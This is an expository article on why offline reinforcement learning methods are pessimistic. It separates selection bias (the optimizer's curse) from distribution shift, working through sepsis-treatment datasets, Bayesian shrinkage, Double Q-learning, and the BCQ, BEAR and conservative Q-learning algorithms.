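# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: selection bias and distribution shift as its justifications

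## Two sources of overestimation in learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past ones. The program collects no further data during training, so it cannot try a decision out to see what happens. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. The approach is attractive in fields where experiments are dangerous or expensive, such as medicine, education and robotics. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), most reinforcement learning for health care is offline because unsafe trial and error on patients is unacceptable.

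Most offline methods are pessimistic. They estimate how good each option is, lower the estimate where the data are weak, and choose the option with the highest lowered estimate. Researchers give two reasons for this. The option that looks best probably ranks first partly by luck, and the data may contain little or no information about the actions a new policy would take. Papers often give both reasons together, although either can hold without the other.

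### A hospital's records

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the patient's organs. Doctors treating sepsis must repeatedly decide how much to give of intravenous fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible combinations per step.

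They then ran a standard learning algorithm on these records, and the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This makes little clinical sense, but it follows from the records. Doctors treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment scores poorly. Almost none of these patients go untreated, so the data contain too few bad outcomes to lower the score for doing nothing.

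The *state* is a description of the situation when a decision is made, here the patient's current measurements, which Gottesman and colleagues grouped into 750 clusters for their main tests. The *action* is the treatment for the next four hours. The *reward* scores the result. It is zero at every step until the last, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state, and the *behaviour policy* is the one followed in the dataset, here by the doctors.

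Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, which is 0.95 in the sepsis study. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected total of these discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Algorithms commonly estimate it with the *Bellman backup*, which builds the estimate for one state out of the estimate for the next:

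Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the recorded next state, and a′ is the action that the policy under study would take in s′. An algorithm that searches for the best policy uses whichever a′ has the highest estimate, so the last term becomes γ times the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions. Building estimates on other estimates is called *bootstrapping*.

The simplest case, called a multi-armed bandit, has a single state. Each arm is an action with an unknown average payoff. The *greedy choice* is the arm with the highest estimated average payoff. *Regret* is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen policy.

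*Coverage* is how much data there is on the states and actions that a given policy would reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) measures it by dividing how often the policy would visit each state-action pair by how often that pair occurs in the data, and taking the largest ratio. An *unsupported action* is one that the dataset never, or almost never, shows in a given state. If the policy would take an action that the data never show in that state, the ratio is infinite. Even large datasets have little data on many pairs. The sepsis patients stayed for 13 steps on average, which gives about 250,000 decisions, but 750 states and 25 treatments make 18,750 pairs. That is an average of about 13 decisions per pair, and doctors do not spread their choices evenly, so some pairs have fewer.

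### Selection bias and distribution shift

Suppose that 25 treatments all have a true survival rate of 79%, the rate among the sepsis patients, and that a hospital has given each to 400 comparable patients. Each observed rate is an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, but the highest of the 25 is on average about two standard errors above the true rate. If the hospital adopts the treatment with the highest observed rate, it will therefore expect about 83% of patients to survive, but only about 79% will.

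Those 4 points are *selection bias*, the upward bias in the estimated value of an option chosen because its estimate was high. Decision theorists call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. The bias depends on how many options the hospital compares and how noisy each estimate is. It shrinks as data accumulate, and would be 0.4 points with 40,000 patients per treatment. All the treatments in this example are equally good, so the hospital's forecast is too high but its choice has zero regret.

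*Distribution shift* is the difference between the states and actions in the data and those that the new policy would produce. It can arise without any choice among estimates. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some of it is unavoidable, because a policy that improves on the behaviour policy has to act differently and will therefore meet different states. More data of the same kind may not help. If doctors always treat a certain kind of patient, ten times as many records from the same doctors will still include no untreated patient of that kind. Any estimate for that case comes from extrapolation, and the resulting *extrapolation error* can make it too high or too low. Gottesman and colleagues warn that algorithms easily become too optimistic about rarely performed actions, and in some cases too pessimistic.

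The literature does not always separate selection bias from distribution shift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a widely used tutorial, attributes distribution shift both to the new states that a policy visits and to maximizing the expected return, so its account of distribution shift includes selection. Four tasks show how the two differ.

| Task | Selection bias | Distribution shift |
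|---|---|---|
| Choosing among equally sampled arms | Yes | No |
| Evaluating one preset policy on data from another | No | Yes |
| Learning the best policy from a fixed dataset | Yes | Usually |
| Evaluating the behaviour policy on its own data | No | No |

When the arms are sampled equally, a policy that always pulls one arm still differs from the even mix in the data, but the difference is harmless because the data cover that arm as well as any other.

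The sepsis study contains an example of each of the other three. The doctors' own policy is the easy one. Its death rate of 21% and average stay of 13 steps imply a value of about 30, and the estimates are close to that figure.

A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors has distribution shift without selection, since nobody picked it for its results. One estimator in the study effectively keeps only patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy from start to finish. Under that estimator, never treating anyone appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors', because the patients who match needed neither treatment and were at lower risk to begin with. Gottesman and colleagues call this selection bias too, but in the epidemiological sense, which refers to how patients end up in the sample rather than how a policy is chosen.

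The learned policy has both problems. A model fitted to the records estimated its value at about 70. A value of about 50 already means that every patient survives, so 70 would also require stays of roughly half the usual length. There was little data to check this estimate against, because on average only 25 of the 3,855 patients held back for testing had received the recommended treatment throughout. The study does not show how much of the excess came from picking the highest estimate and how much from missing data.

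That division affects the choice of remedy, as an argument over a similar system shows. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, also divides sepsis patients into 750 states and, as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes it, takes the treatment with the largest value estimate in each. Critics objected, as *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises, that for severely ill patients the common treatments have consistently low rewards while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had allowed only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the suggested treatment more than 5% of the time.

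This is a reasonable answer to the problem of unsupported actions, but it does much less to reduce selection bias. In a state with 330 recorded decisions, 5% is about 17, and a survival rate estimated from 17 patients has a standard error of around 10 percentage points, so the highest of several such estimates will still be inflated.

Hospital data have another problem, separate from these two sources of overestimation. Doctors choose treatments partly from information missing from the record, so a treatment can look harmful because sicker patients receive it. Zhao notes that pessimistic algorithms reduce extrapolation beyond the data but cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

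### How a maximum and a backup spread errors

In problems with many steps, bootstrapping links selection bias and distribution shift. In a hypothetical example, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting. In a late stage of an illness, the usual treatment saves 79% of patients, and thousands of records confirm this. A rare treatment saves 60%, but the hospital has tried it on only four people. Suppose all four survived, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The rare treatment then has an estimated survival rate of 100%, so a greedy policy chooses it.

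One stage earlier, doctors can either treat at once, which saves 90% of patients, or wait, which leads to the late stage. Waiting saves 79% at best, but the backup assigns it the highest estimate from the late stage, 100%, so the learned policy waits. Under that policy 60% of patients survive, when 90% could have, so the regret is 30 percentage points. This can happen even if the hospital has excellent data on waiting, because the error comes from an estimate based on four patients at the later stage, and the backup carries it into the earlier decision.

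One rare treatment has only a 13% chance of a perfect record, but with 20 of them spread over different states, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 94%, and taking the maximum will select it. Errors also accumulate across steps. If the maximum at each step adds an upward error b, the estimate at the start of a 13-step stay includes a total error of b(1 + γ + … + γ¹²), which is about 9.7b when γ is 0.95.

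The upward bias comes from taking a maximum over actions, not from bootstrapping alone. When an algorithm evaluates the doctors' own policy, the backup uses the actions the doctors took next, and positive and negative errors partly cancel. When it evaluates a preset policy that departs from the data, the backup uses estimates for unsupported actions and passes on their errors, whether too high or too low.

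This example needed only a table of averages. Neural networks make the problem worse because they output a value for every action, including actions missing from the dataset. In *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) state formally that the backup evaluates the new policy's actions using Q-values fitted to the behaviour policy's actions, so the result is reliable only where the two policies agree. Levine and colleagues add that only unfamiliar actions cause errors during training, because the backup starts from recorded states. Unfamiliar states cause errors later, when the policy is in use.

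A program that could act in the world would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. Offline learning has no such correction. Levine and colleagues reproduce a test on a simulated running robot in which performance first improved and then fell sharply as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. This is only one task, but it suggests that sampling noise was not the sole cause, since its effect should have faded with more data.

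### What the penalty is for

A pessimistic method subtracts a *penalty* from each estimate before it chooses. A common form is the *lower confidence bound*, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty, set so that the true value probably lies above the result. The penalty would be large for the rare treatment with four survivors and almost zero for the usual treatment with thousands of records, so the policy would choose the usual one. Conservative Q-learning and pessimistic value iteration, two well-known offline methods, apply the idea to decisions with many steps.

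Overestimates are more worrying than underestimates for a general reason. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove that the regret of choosing by an estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so one badly overestimated option can make it large. A penalty shrinks the second term but enlarges the first. In their analysis, a coefficient between 0 (the greedy choice) and 1 (the full penalty) sets this trade-off, and the best value generally lies in between.

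Buckman and colleagues attribute the damage from overestimates to the optimizer's curse, and in response they recommend choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. The curse describes what happens on average when someone picks the highest of many noisy estimates, whereas their recommendation addresses the worst case consistent with the data. In the example of 25 equally tested treatments, a penalty that depends only on the number of patients lowers every estimate by the same amount, so it can correct the forecast without changing which treatment is chosen. An action with no data has no sampling error to calculate, so the size of its penalty has to come from an assumption about how bad the action could be. Most practical problems fall between these extremes, with some data on many actions and very little on others. In those problems, does pessimism correct a biased choice,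 guard against possibilities the data cannot rule out, or both? And does the right size of the penalty depend on the answer?

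## The optimizer's curse and its Bayesian remedy, 1993 to 2010

In the early 1990s several researchers tried to combine Q-learning with neural networks and failed. Theorists had proved that Q-learning, which uses the backup with a maximum, works when a table stores every value separately. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, looked at cases where learning failed even though the network could have represented a good set of values, and traced the failures to the maximum.

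Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size of the upward bias for n equally good actions at the next state, whose estimates have independent errors uniformly distributed between −ε and +ε. On average the estimate for the earlier state rises by γc, where

c = ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With two actions, c is a third of ε, and with five, two thirds. The excess is zero if one action is so much better than the rest that its error range does not overlap theirs. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games, where few are.

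The excess can ruin a policy. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, the values of its moves should rise as it gets closer. The last move is worth 1, and the one before it is worth γ. If taking the maximum adds c to the last move's estimate, the estimate for the earlier move becomes γ(1 + c). This is more than 1 when γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), so the values fall as the robot nears the goal. With five actions and ε = 0.1, this happens at discount factors above about 0.94. On longer routes, smaller errors are enough to cause failure. For a route of 60 moves, the analysis predicts failure at every discount factor if ε is above about 0.0094. In simulations with a five-action robot, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, and one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

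These errors came from the fitted function, not from chance in the data. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, later produced the same bias without any randomness. They gave ten actions identical true values, took exact readings at a different set of states for each action, and fitted a polynomial to each set. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every reading but was less accurate between them, and the overestimation grew. A maximum can therefore select extrapolation error as easily as sampling error, which makes the two sources of overestimation hard to distinguish in practice.

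### Why the chosen option disappoints

Decision analysts encountered the same bias when advising companies on investments. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker with n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, the value an analyst with unlimited time and money would calculate. The actual analysis, perhaps a $50,000 consulting study, gives an estimate Vᵢ. Smith and Winkler assumed that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that, whatever the true values, each Vᵢ equals μᵢ on average.

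The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. Call this option k, and call the truly best option m. The disappointment is Vₖ − μₖ, and the proof that it is never negative on average takes one line:

Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₘ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than m, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than k. The last expression averages zero because m does not depend on the estimates and Vₘ is unbiased. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, normal or equally large. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) gives a sharper version that also covers ties: the highest estimate exceeds the best true value on average, unless every option that is truly best is certain to have the highest estimate.

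To find the size of the disappointment, take n equally good options with independent standard normal errors. The probability that a single error is below x is Φ(x), so the probability that all n are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, and the mean of that density is

∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density. The result is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, in units of the standard error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out this calculation next to Smith and Winkler's own examples. The growth is slow, and going from 100 options to 1,000 adds only about 0.73.

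The disappointment is smaller when the estimates share errors. Estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all depend on one guess about how much oil is there, and if that guess is too high, every option looks better than it is. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winning estimate is too high by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, the average excess is zero.

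### Disappointment and regret

A biased estimate does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. With 100 equally good options, the forecast for the chosen one is on average 2.51 standard errors too high, but regret is zero because no other option would have been better. Regret was zero for the same reason with the hospital's 25 equal treatments.

Another of Smith and Winkler's examples has three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard normal errors. The regret column below follows from the same assumptions.

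| Gap Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | All are equal | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and regret is then zero. Regret is greatest when the gap between them is a little under one standard error, because the options then differ enough for a mistake to matter but are close enough for estimation errors to reverse their order.

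The disappointment figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), in which Smith and Winkler replaced the original ones because of a mistake in their simulation. For a gap of 1 they had first printed 0.22. That number matches the excess of the winning estimate over the true value of the best option, whereas disappointment compares it with the true value of the chosen option. The difference of 0.32 is the regret:

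disappointment = (winning estimate − best true value) + regret

A forecast can therefore disappoint because the estimate was inflated, because the choice was wrong, or both.

Inflated forecasts also do harm when people use them to decide whether to adopt a new policy. Researchers often fit a model to past outcomes and use it to predict what a learned policy would achieve. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined this practice for algorithms that match refugees to locations. The method produced estimated gains of about 60% even when the true effect was zero.

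### Shrinking toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision maker believed beforehand. Suppose that the prior belief about each option is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance τ², and that the estimate V has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given V, is proportional to

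exp[ −(μ − μ₀)²/(2τ²) − (V − μ)²/(2σ²) ]

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the updated belief is also normal and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − μ₀)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

posterior mean = μ₀ + w(V − μ₀), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one. A similar formula holds for success rates. Cook (2026) explains in *Posterior mean* that the prior then counts as a certain number of earlier observations.

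If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and every estimate has an error variance of 1, then w is one half, so an estimate of 2 becomes 1 and an estimate of −1 becomes −0.5. The ranking stays the same because every estimate moves halfway toward 0. The ranking can change when the error variances differ. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.4, while an estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 0.8 and now ranks higher.

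A penalty would also demote the noisier option in that pair, but shrinkage differs from a penalty because it raises estimates that start below the prior mean as well as lowering those above it. An estimate of −1 with an error variance of 4 rises to −0.2, while an estimate of −0.5 with an error variance of 0.25 rises only to −0.4. The noisier option therefore ends up with the higher posterior mean, whereas a penalty that grows with uncertainty would have kept it below the other.

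If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment. The estimates determine the choice, and given those estimates, the chosen option's expected true value is by definition its posterior mean. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates. In a passage quoted in a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler explain that the original estimates are unbiased given the true values, which the decision maker does not know, while the posterior means are unbiased given the estimates, which the decision maker does know.

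The same reasoning shows that this rule makes the best choices on average, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. An option's expected true value is its posterior mean whichever rule picks it, and this rule picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

Shrinkage can correct the forecast of the chosen option's value without improving the choice, as an example with ten options shows. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and every error variance is also 1. The estimates then have a variance of 2, and the highest of them averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Shrinkage halves every estimate, so the same option is chosen, but its forecast now averages 1.09, which matches its average true value. The best of the ten options is worth 1.54 on average, so expected regret is 0.45 with or without shrinkage. Shrinkage can improve the choice only when some estimates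 are noisier than others.

### When the prior is wrong

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also discusses a puzzle about this guarantee. A very wide prior hardly changes the estimates, so choosing by posterior mean is then almost the same as choosing greedily, yet only the greedy choice is supposed to disappoint. If the true values really did vary that widely, errors would rarely change which option came first, and the greedy choice would hardly disappoint either. Both choices disappoint when someone picks a wide prior out of ignorance and the true values in fact lie close together.

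In the ten-option example, someone who assumes a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 uses a weight of 0.8. The forecast is then 1.74 and the result 1.09, a disappointment of 0.65. Assuming a variance of 0.25 gives a forecast of 0.44, which the result exceeds by 0.65. Both assumptions lead to the same choice because the noise is equal across options.

With unequal noise, a wrong prior also distorts the choice. If the prior mean is too high by d, an option's posterior mean is too high by (1 − w)d. This error is close to zero for an option with plenty of data and equals d for an option with none, so an overoptimistic prior favours untried options.

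In the earlier hospital example, the usual treatment saves 79% of patients, and all four patients given a rare treatment survived. Which treatment the hospital chooses can depend on its prior. Suppose its prior for the rare treatment carries the same weight as data from 20 earlier patients, 70% of whom survived. The posterior mean is then (14 + 4)/24, or 75%, and the hospital keeps the usual treatment without applying any penalty. If the prior survival rate is 80% instead, the posterior mean is 83% and the hospital switches. Four patients are too few to outweigh the difference between these priors, and for a treatment with no patients, the posterior mean is the prior mean.

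One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the prior mean as uncertain and uses the estimates for all the options to help determine it. An example from another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* can illustrate this. Someone must choose among ten boxes of coins. One has an exact label of 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each label is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The greedy choice is the box marked 60. However, the nine labels vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone, so the true numbers are probably close together. A prior fitted to the nine labels has a mean of 48.6 and shrinks the 60 to about 49, which is less than 50. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so the box with the exact label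 was the right choice, although the shrunken estimate was still too high.

The Bayesian remedy assumes that the options are broadly alike. Noisy estimates of what nine boxes contain can inform a guess about a tenth if someone filled all ten in the same way. But results from treatments that doctors use may be a poor guide to treatments they avoid, and hospital records are not enough to determine whether this is the case.

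Ben-Haim raises a broader objection to Smith and Winkler's solution by asking where its probability distributions are supposed to come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing among charitable projects, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly. Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. For an estimate V, a minimum v and an error scale s, this means choosing the largest (V − v)/s. This ratio is the number of multiples of s that can be subtracted from V before it falls below v, so the rule is related to the lower confidence bound. Someone must still choose the minimum and the error scales, and for an action with no data the error scale is as hard to justify as a prior. Bayesian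 methods for offline reinforcement learning face the same difficulty.

### Splitting the data

Data splitting corrects the forecast without a prior. An analyst divides the data at random into halves A and B, picks the option with the highest estimate in A, and reports that option's estimate from B. The errors in B did not influence the choice, so they average zero for the chosen option.

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), applied this idea to the backup. The paper cites Smith and Winkler but not Thrun and Schwartz, who had analysed the same bias in the same algorithm 17 years earlier. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values. Each new experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. When it is the turn of table A, the algorithm finds the action a\* with the highest value in table A at the next state, but reads the value of that action from table B:

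Qᴬ(s, a) ← Qᴬ(s, a) + α [ r + γ Qᴮ(s′, a\*) − Qᴬ(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Updates to table B swap the roles.

Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away. Almost every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with one schedule of learning rates valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Double Q-learning got close to the true values much sooner. Ordinary Q-learning overvalued all the bets by about the same amount, so the errors did no harm when comparing one bet with another. But walking away has a known value of $0, so a greedy policy would have kept betting.

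A second test used a small grid in which each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was about as far from the truth as Q-learning's. Its better policy therefore did not come from a more accurate estimate of that value.

Splitting leaves less data for each choice. In the ten-option example, choosing with half the data doubles the error variance to 2. The chosen option is then worth 0.89 on average instead of 1.09, and regret rises from 0.45 to 0.65. Double Q-learning avoids part of this loss because the program can combine both tables when it decides how to act. Splitting also gives an unbiased estimate only of the chosen option's value. That estimate is on average lower than the best option's value whenever the choice might be wrong, and van Hasselt explains in a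 2013 paper that in most cases of interest no unbiased estimator of the best option's value exists. He cites an artificial classification problem in which the true error rate was 50%. The best result among the settings tried gave an estimate of 41.7%, while a method based on splitting gave 54.2%.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the method to deep networks and tested it on Atari games. In two games where the ordinary algorithm's overestimates were extreme, its scores fell when the overestimation began, while the new version learned much more stably. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

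In all these experiments the program could keep collecting data. Van Hasselt's proof that double Q-learning finds the best policy requires it to try every action in every state an unlimited number of times, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. If the hospital splits its four patients on the rare treatment into two pairs, both pairs show 100% survival. Across many such hospitals, survival in the second pair would average the true 60%, but this hospital has only its own four patients. If it had no patients on the treatment, neither half of the data would include any, and the networks trained on each half would both have to extrapolate.

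Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested a remedy that would apply in that situation. Among several ways to reduce overestimation, they proposed making the fitted function predict low values where data points are sparse, or training it on invented data points with low values. They wanted to address the errors that come from taking a maximum, not missing data, and they reported no test of either idea.

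## Unsupported actions and the first conservative algorithms, 2018 to 2020

By 2018 several deep reinforcement learning algorithms could, in theory, learn from data collected by any policy. In practice, researchers trained them while the agent was still acting, so much of the data came from policies close to the current one. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained standard algorithms without new data and found that they failed.

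### Two agents with the same data

The main tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the DDPG algorithm. A robot's actions are continuous forces, so a program cannot list them all and pick the one with the highest Q-value. DDPG instead trains one neural network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to output the action the critic rates highest. Actor-critic methods like this still take a maximum, but only approximately.

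Fujimoto and colleagues trained a DDPG agent on each of three datasets without letting it control the robot:

- *Final buffer.* Another DDPG agent trained for a million steps with strong random noise in its actions, and the dataset contains everything it experienced.
- *Concurrent.* Two agents trained side by side for a million steps. One controlled the robot, and both learned from the same growing record of its experience.
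- *Imitation.* A trained expert collected a million steps.

In all three tests the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, including in every trial of the concurrent test. The offline agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the data-collecting agent's estimates stayed stable. With expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, because the critic had extrapolated high values for them.

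Both agents in the concurrent test used the same algorithm and the same records, so neither taking the maximum over estimated values nor the size of the dataset can explain the gap by itself. However, only one agent could try overrated actions and correct their estimates. Trying an action can correct its estimate whether chance or missing data inflated it, so the test does not separate selection bias from distribution shift.

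### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues call the problem extrapolation error and trace it to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions that the new policy would produce. They list three causes:

- *Absent data.* If the dataset has nothing close to a state-action pair, its estimate can be arbitrarily bad.
- *Model bias.* The backup averages over the next states in the dataset, and a finite sample of these can differ from the true probabilities.
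- *Training mismatch.* A network fits common pairs more closely than rare ones, so it can be inaccurate on actions that the new policy prefers and the behaviour policy seldom took.

Model bias is ordinary sampling error, although it is listed here under extrapolation. The rare treatment that all four patients survived is an example, because more records would correct its estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error is not necessarily biased upward. Combined with a maximum, however, it becomes a source of noise that can cause lasting overestimation, a point for which they cite Thrun and Schwartz. Overestimation can even be useful when an agent collects its own data, because overrating an unfamiliar action leads the agent to explore it. On this account, missing data create the error and taking the maximum biases it upward, so the two reasons for pessimism, distribution shift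 and selection bias, are two stages of the same failure.

### Staying close to the data

Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), restricts which actions the backup may consider. In its simplest form, with a table of values, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over those a′ that the dataset shows in s′

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this finds the best policy among those that take only recorded actions, and that the result is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof requires a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, so one record is enough to learn everything about a state-action pair. If outcomes are random, as they are in medicine, an exact evaluation may need infinitely many records. For example, the treatment with four survivors appears in the data, so the constraint permits it,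 and taking the maximum still selects it because its estimated survival rate is 100%.

With continuous actions, almost no action occurs twice in the data, so the full version of BCQ trains a generative model to produce actions that resemble the recorded ones. It samples n candidates from this model, adjusts each by at most Φ with a second network, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ imitates the behaviour policy when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow. It also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which penalises actions on which the critics disagree.

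BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in every test. In a further test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had heavy noise added to its other actions, and BCQ did much better than this demonstrator. Plain imitation beat BCQ only when the data came from an expert without added noise. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), tested a version for discrete actions on Atari games, using data from a single policy. This version outperformed the existing algorithms, which did worse than the policy that collected the data.

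Staying close to the data is a disadvantage when the behaviour policy is poor. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argued in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) that BCQ in effect keeps the new policy's action probabilities near the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, the new policy will too, even when a much better one could be learned from the data. Their method, BEAR, tries to restrict the new policy only to the behaviour policy's *support*, the set of actions that the behaviour policy takes with more than some small probability ε. Within that set, the new policy may put all its probability on one action.

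For example, suppose doctors give treatment A to 95% of patients and treatment B to 5%, and B is better. A policy that has to match the doctors' probabilities will rarely give B, but one that only has to stay within the support can always give it, provided ε is below 5%.

The choice of ε involves a trade-off, which Kumar and colleagues express as a bound on the average loss in value:

loss ≤ γCδ/(1 − γ)² + b/(1 − γ)

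Here δ is the average size of the errors in the backup, C measures how far the permitted policies can depart from the data, and b is the value lost in a single backup because the constraint rules out better actions. A stricter constraint lowers C and raises b. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound multiplies Cδ by 380 and b by 20, so small errors on poorly covered actions can add more to the bound than a moderate restriction does.

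BEAR cannot compute the support exactly, so it compares a few sampled actions from each policy. With small samples, the statistic it uses depends more on which actions occur than on how often they occur. With data from a partly trained policy, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, which often scored close to plain imitation.

Two of the BEAR experiments are evidence that actions missing from the data, rather than maximization alone, were a main cause of the failures on these tasks. In a test on a simulated running robot, which Levine and colleagues later reproduced, more expert data did not fix the failure. In the other experiment, the data came from a policy that acted entirely at random, and an ordinary algorithm with no constraint often learned well. Random data leave few actions unsupported, but the ordinary algorithm still maximizes over its estimates.

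A support constraint does not eliminate selection bias, because a threshold on an action's probability does not account for the number of records. The AI Clinician's restriction to treatments that doctors gave fairly often has the same limitation.

### The loss function of conservative Q-learning

BCQ and BEAR restrict the policy, but Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) lowered the Q-values instead in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) makes two changes to the usual loss, which is half the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and its target T(s, a), the value that the backup gives.

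The first adds a penalty to the loss, equal to α times the average Q-value of actions drawn from a distribution μ. Minimizing the loss therefore lowers those Q-values, and a larger α lowers them more. If μ is the policy under study, the penalty applies to the actions that policy prefers.

The other change subtracts α times the average Q-value of the actions in the dataset, which pushes those values back up. For a single state, with β for the behaviour policy's action probabilities, the loss becomes

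α Σₐ [μ(a|s) − β(a|s)] Q(s, a) + ½ Σₐ β(a|s) [Q(s, a) − T(s, a)]²

When a table stores each Q-value separately, the minimum is easy to find. The derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is α(μ − β) + β(Q − T), and setting it to zero gives

Q(s, a) = T(s, a) − α [μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

The penalty therefore depends on how much more often μ takes the action than the behaviour policy does. Suppose doctors give the usual treatment to 80% of patients and a rarer one to 20%, and the new policy reverses these shares. The ratio for the rarer treatment is 4, so its Q-value falls by 3α. The ratio for the usual treatment is 0.25, so its Q-value rises by 0.75α. The two changes cancel when averaged over the doctors' choices, but they lower the value by 2.25α when averaged over the new policy's choices.

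That average is never a bonus. When μ equals the new policy π, it is α times

Σₐ π(a|s) [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1] = Σₐ [π(a|s) − β(a|s)]² / β(a|s)

which is zero only if the two policies are the same.

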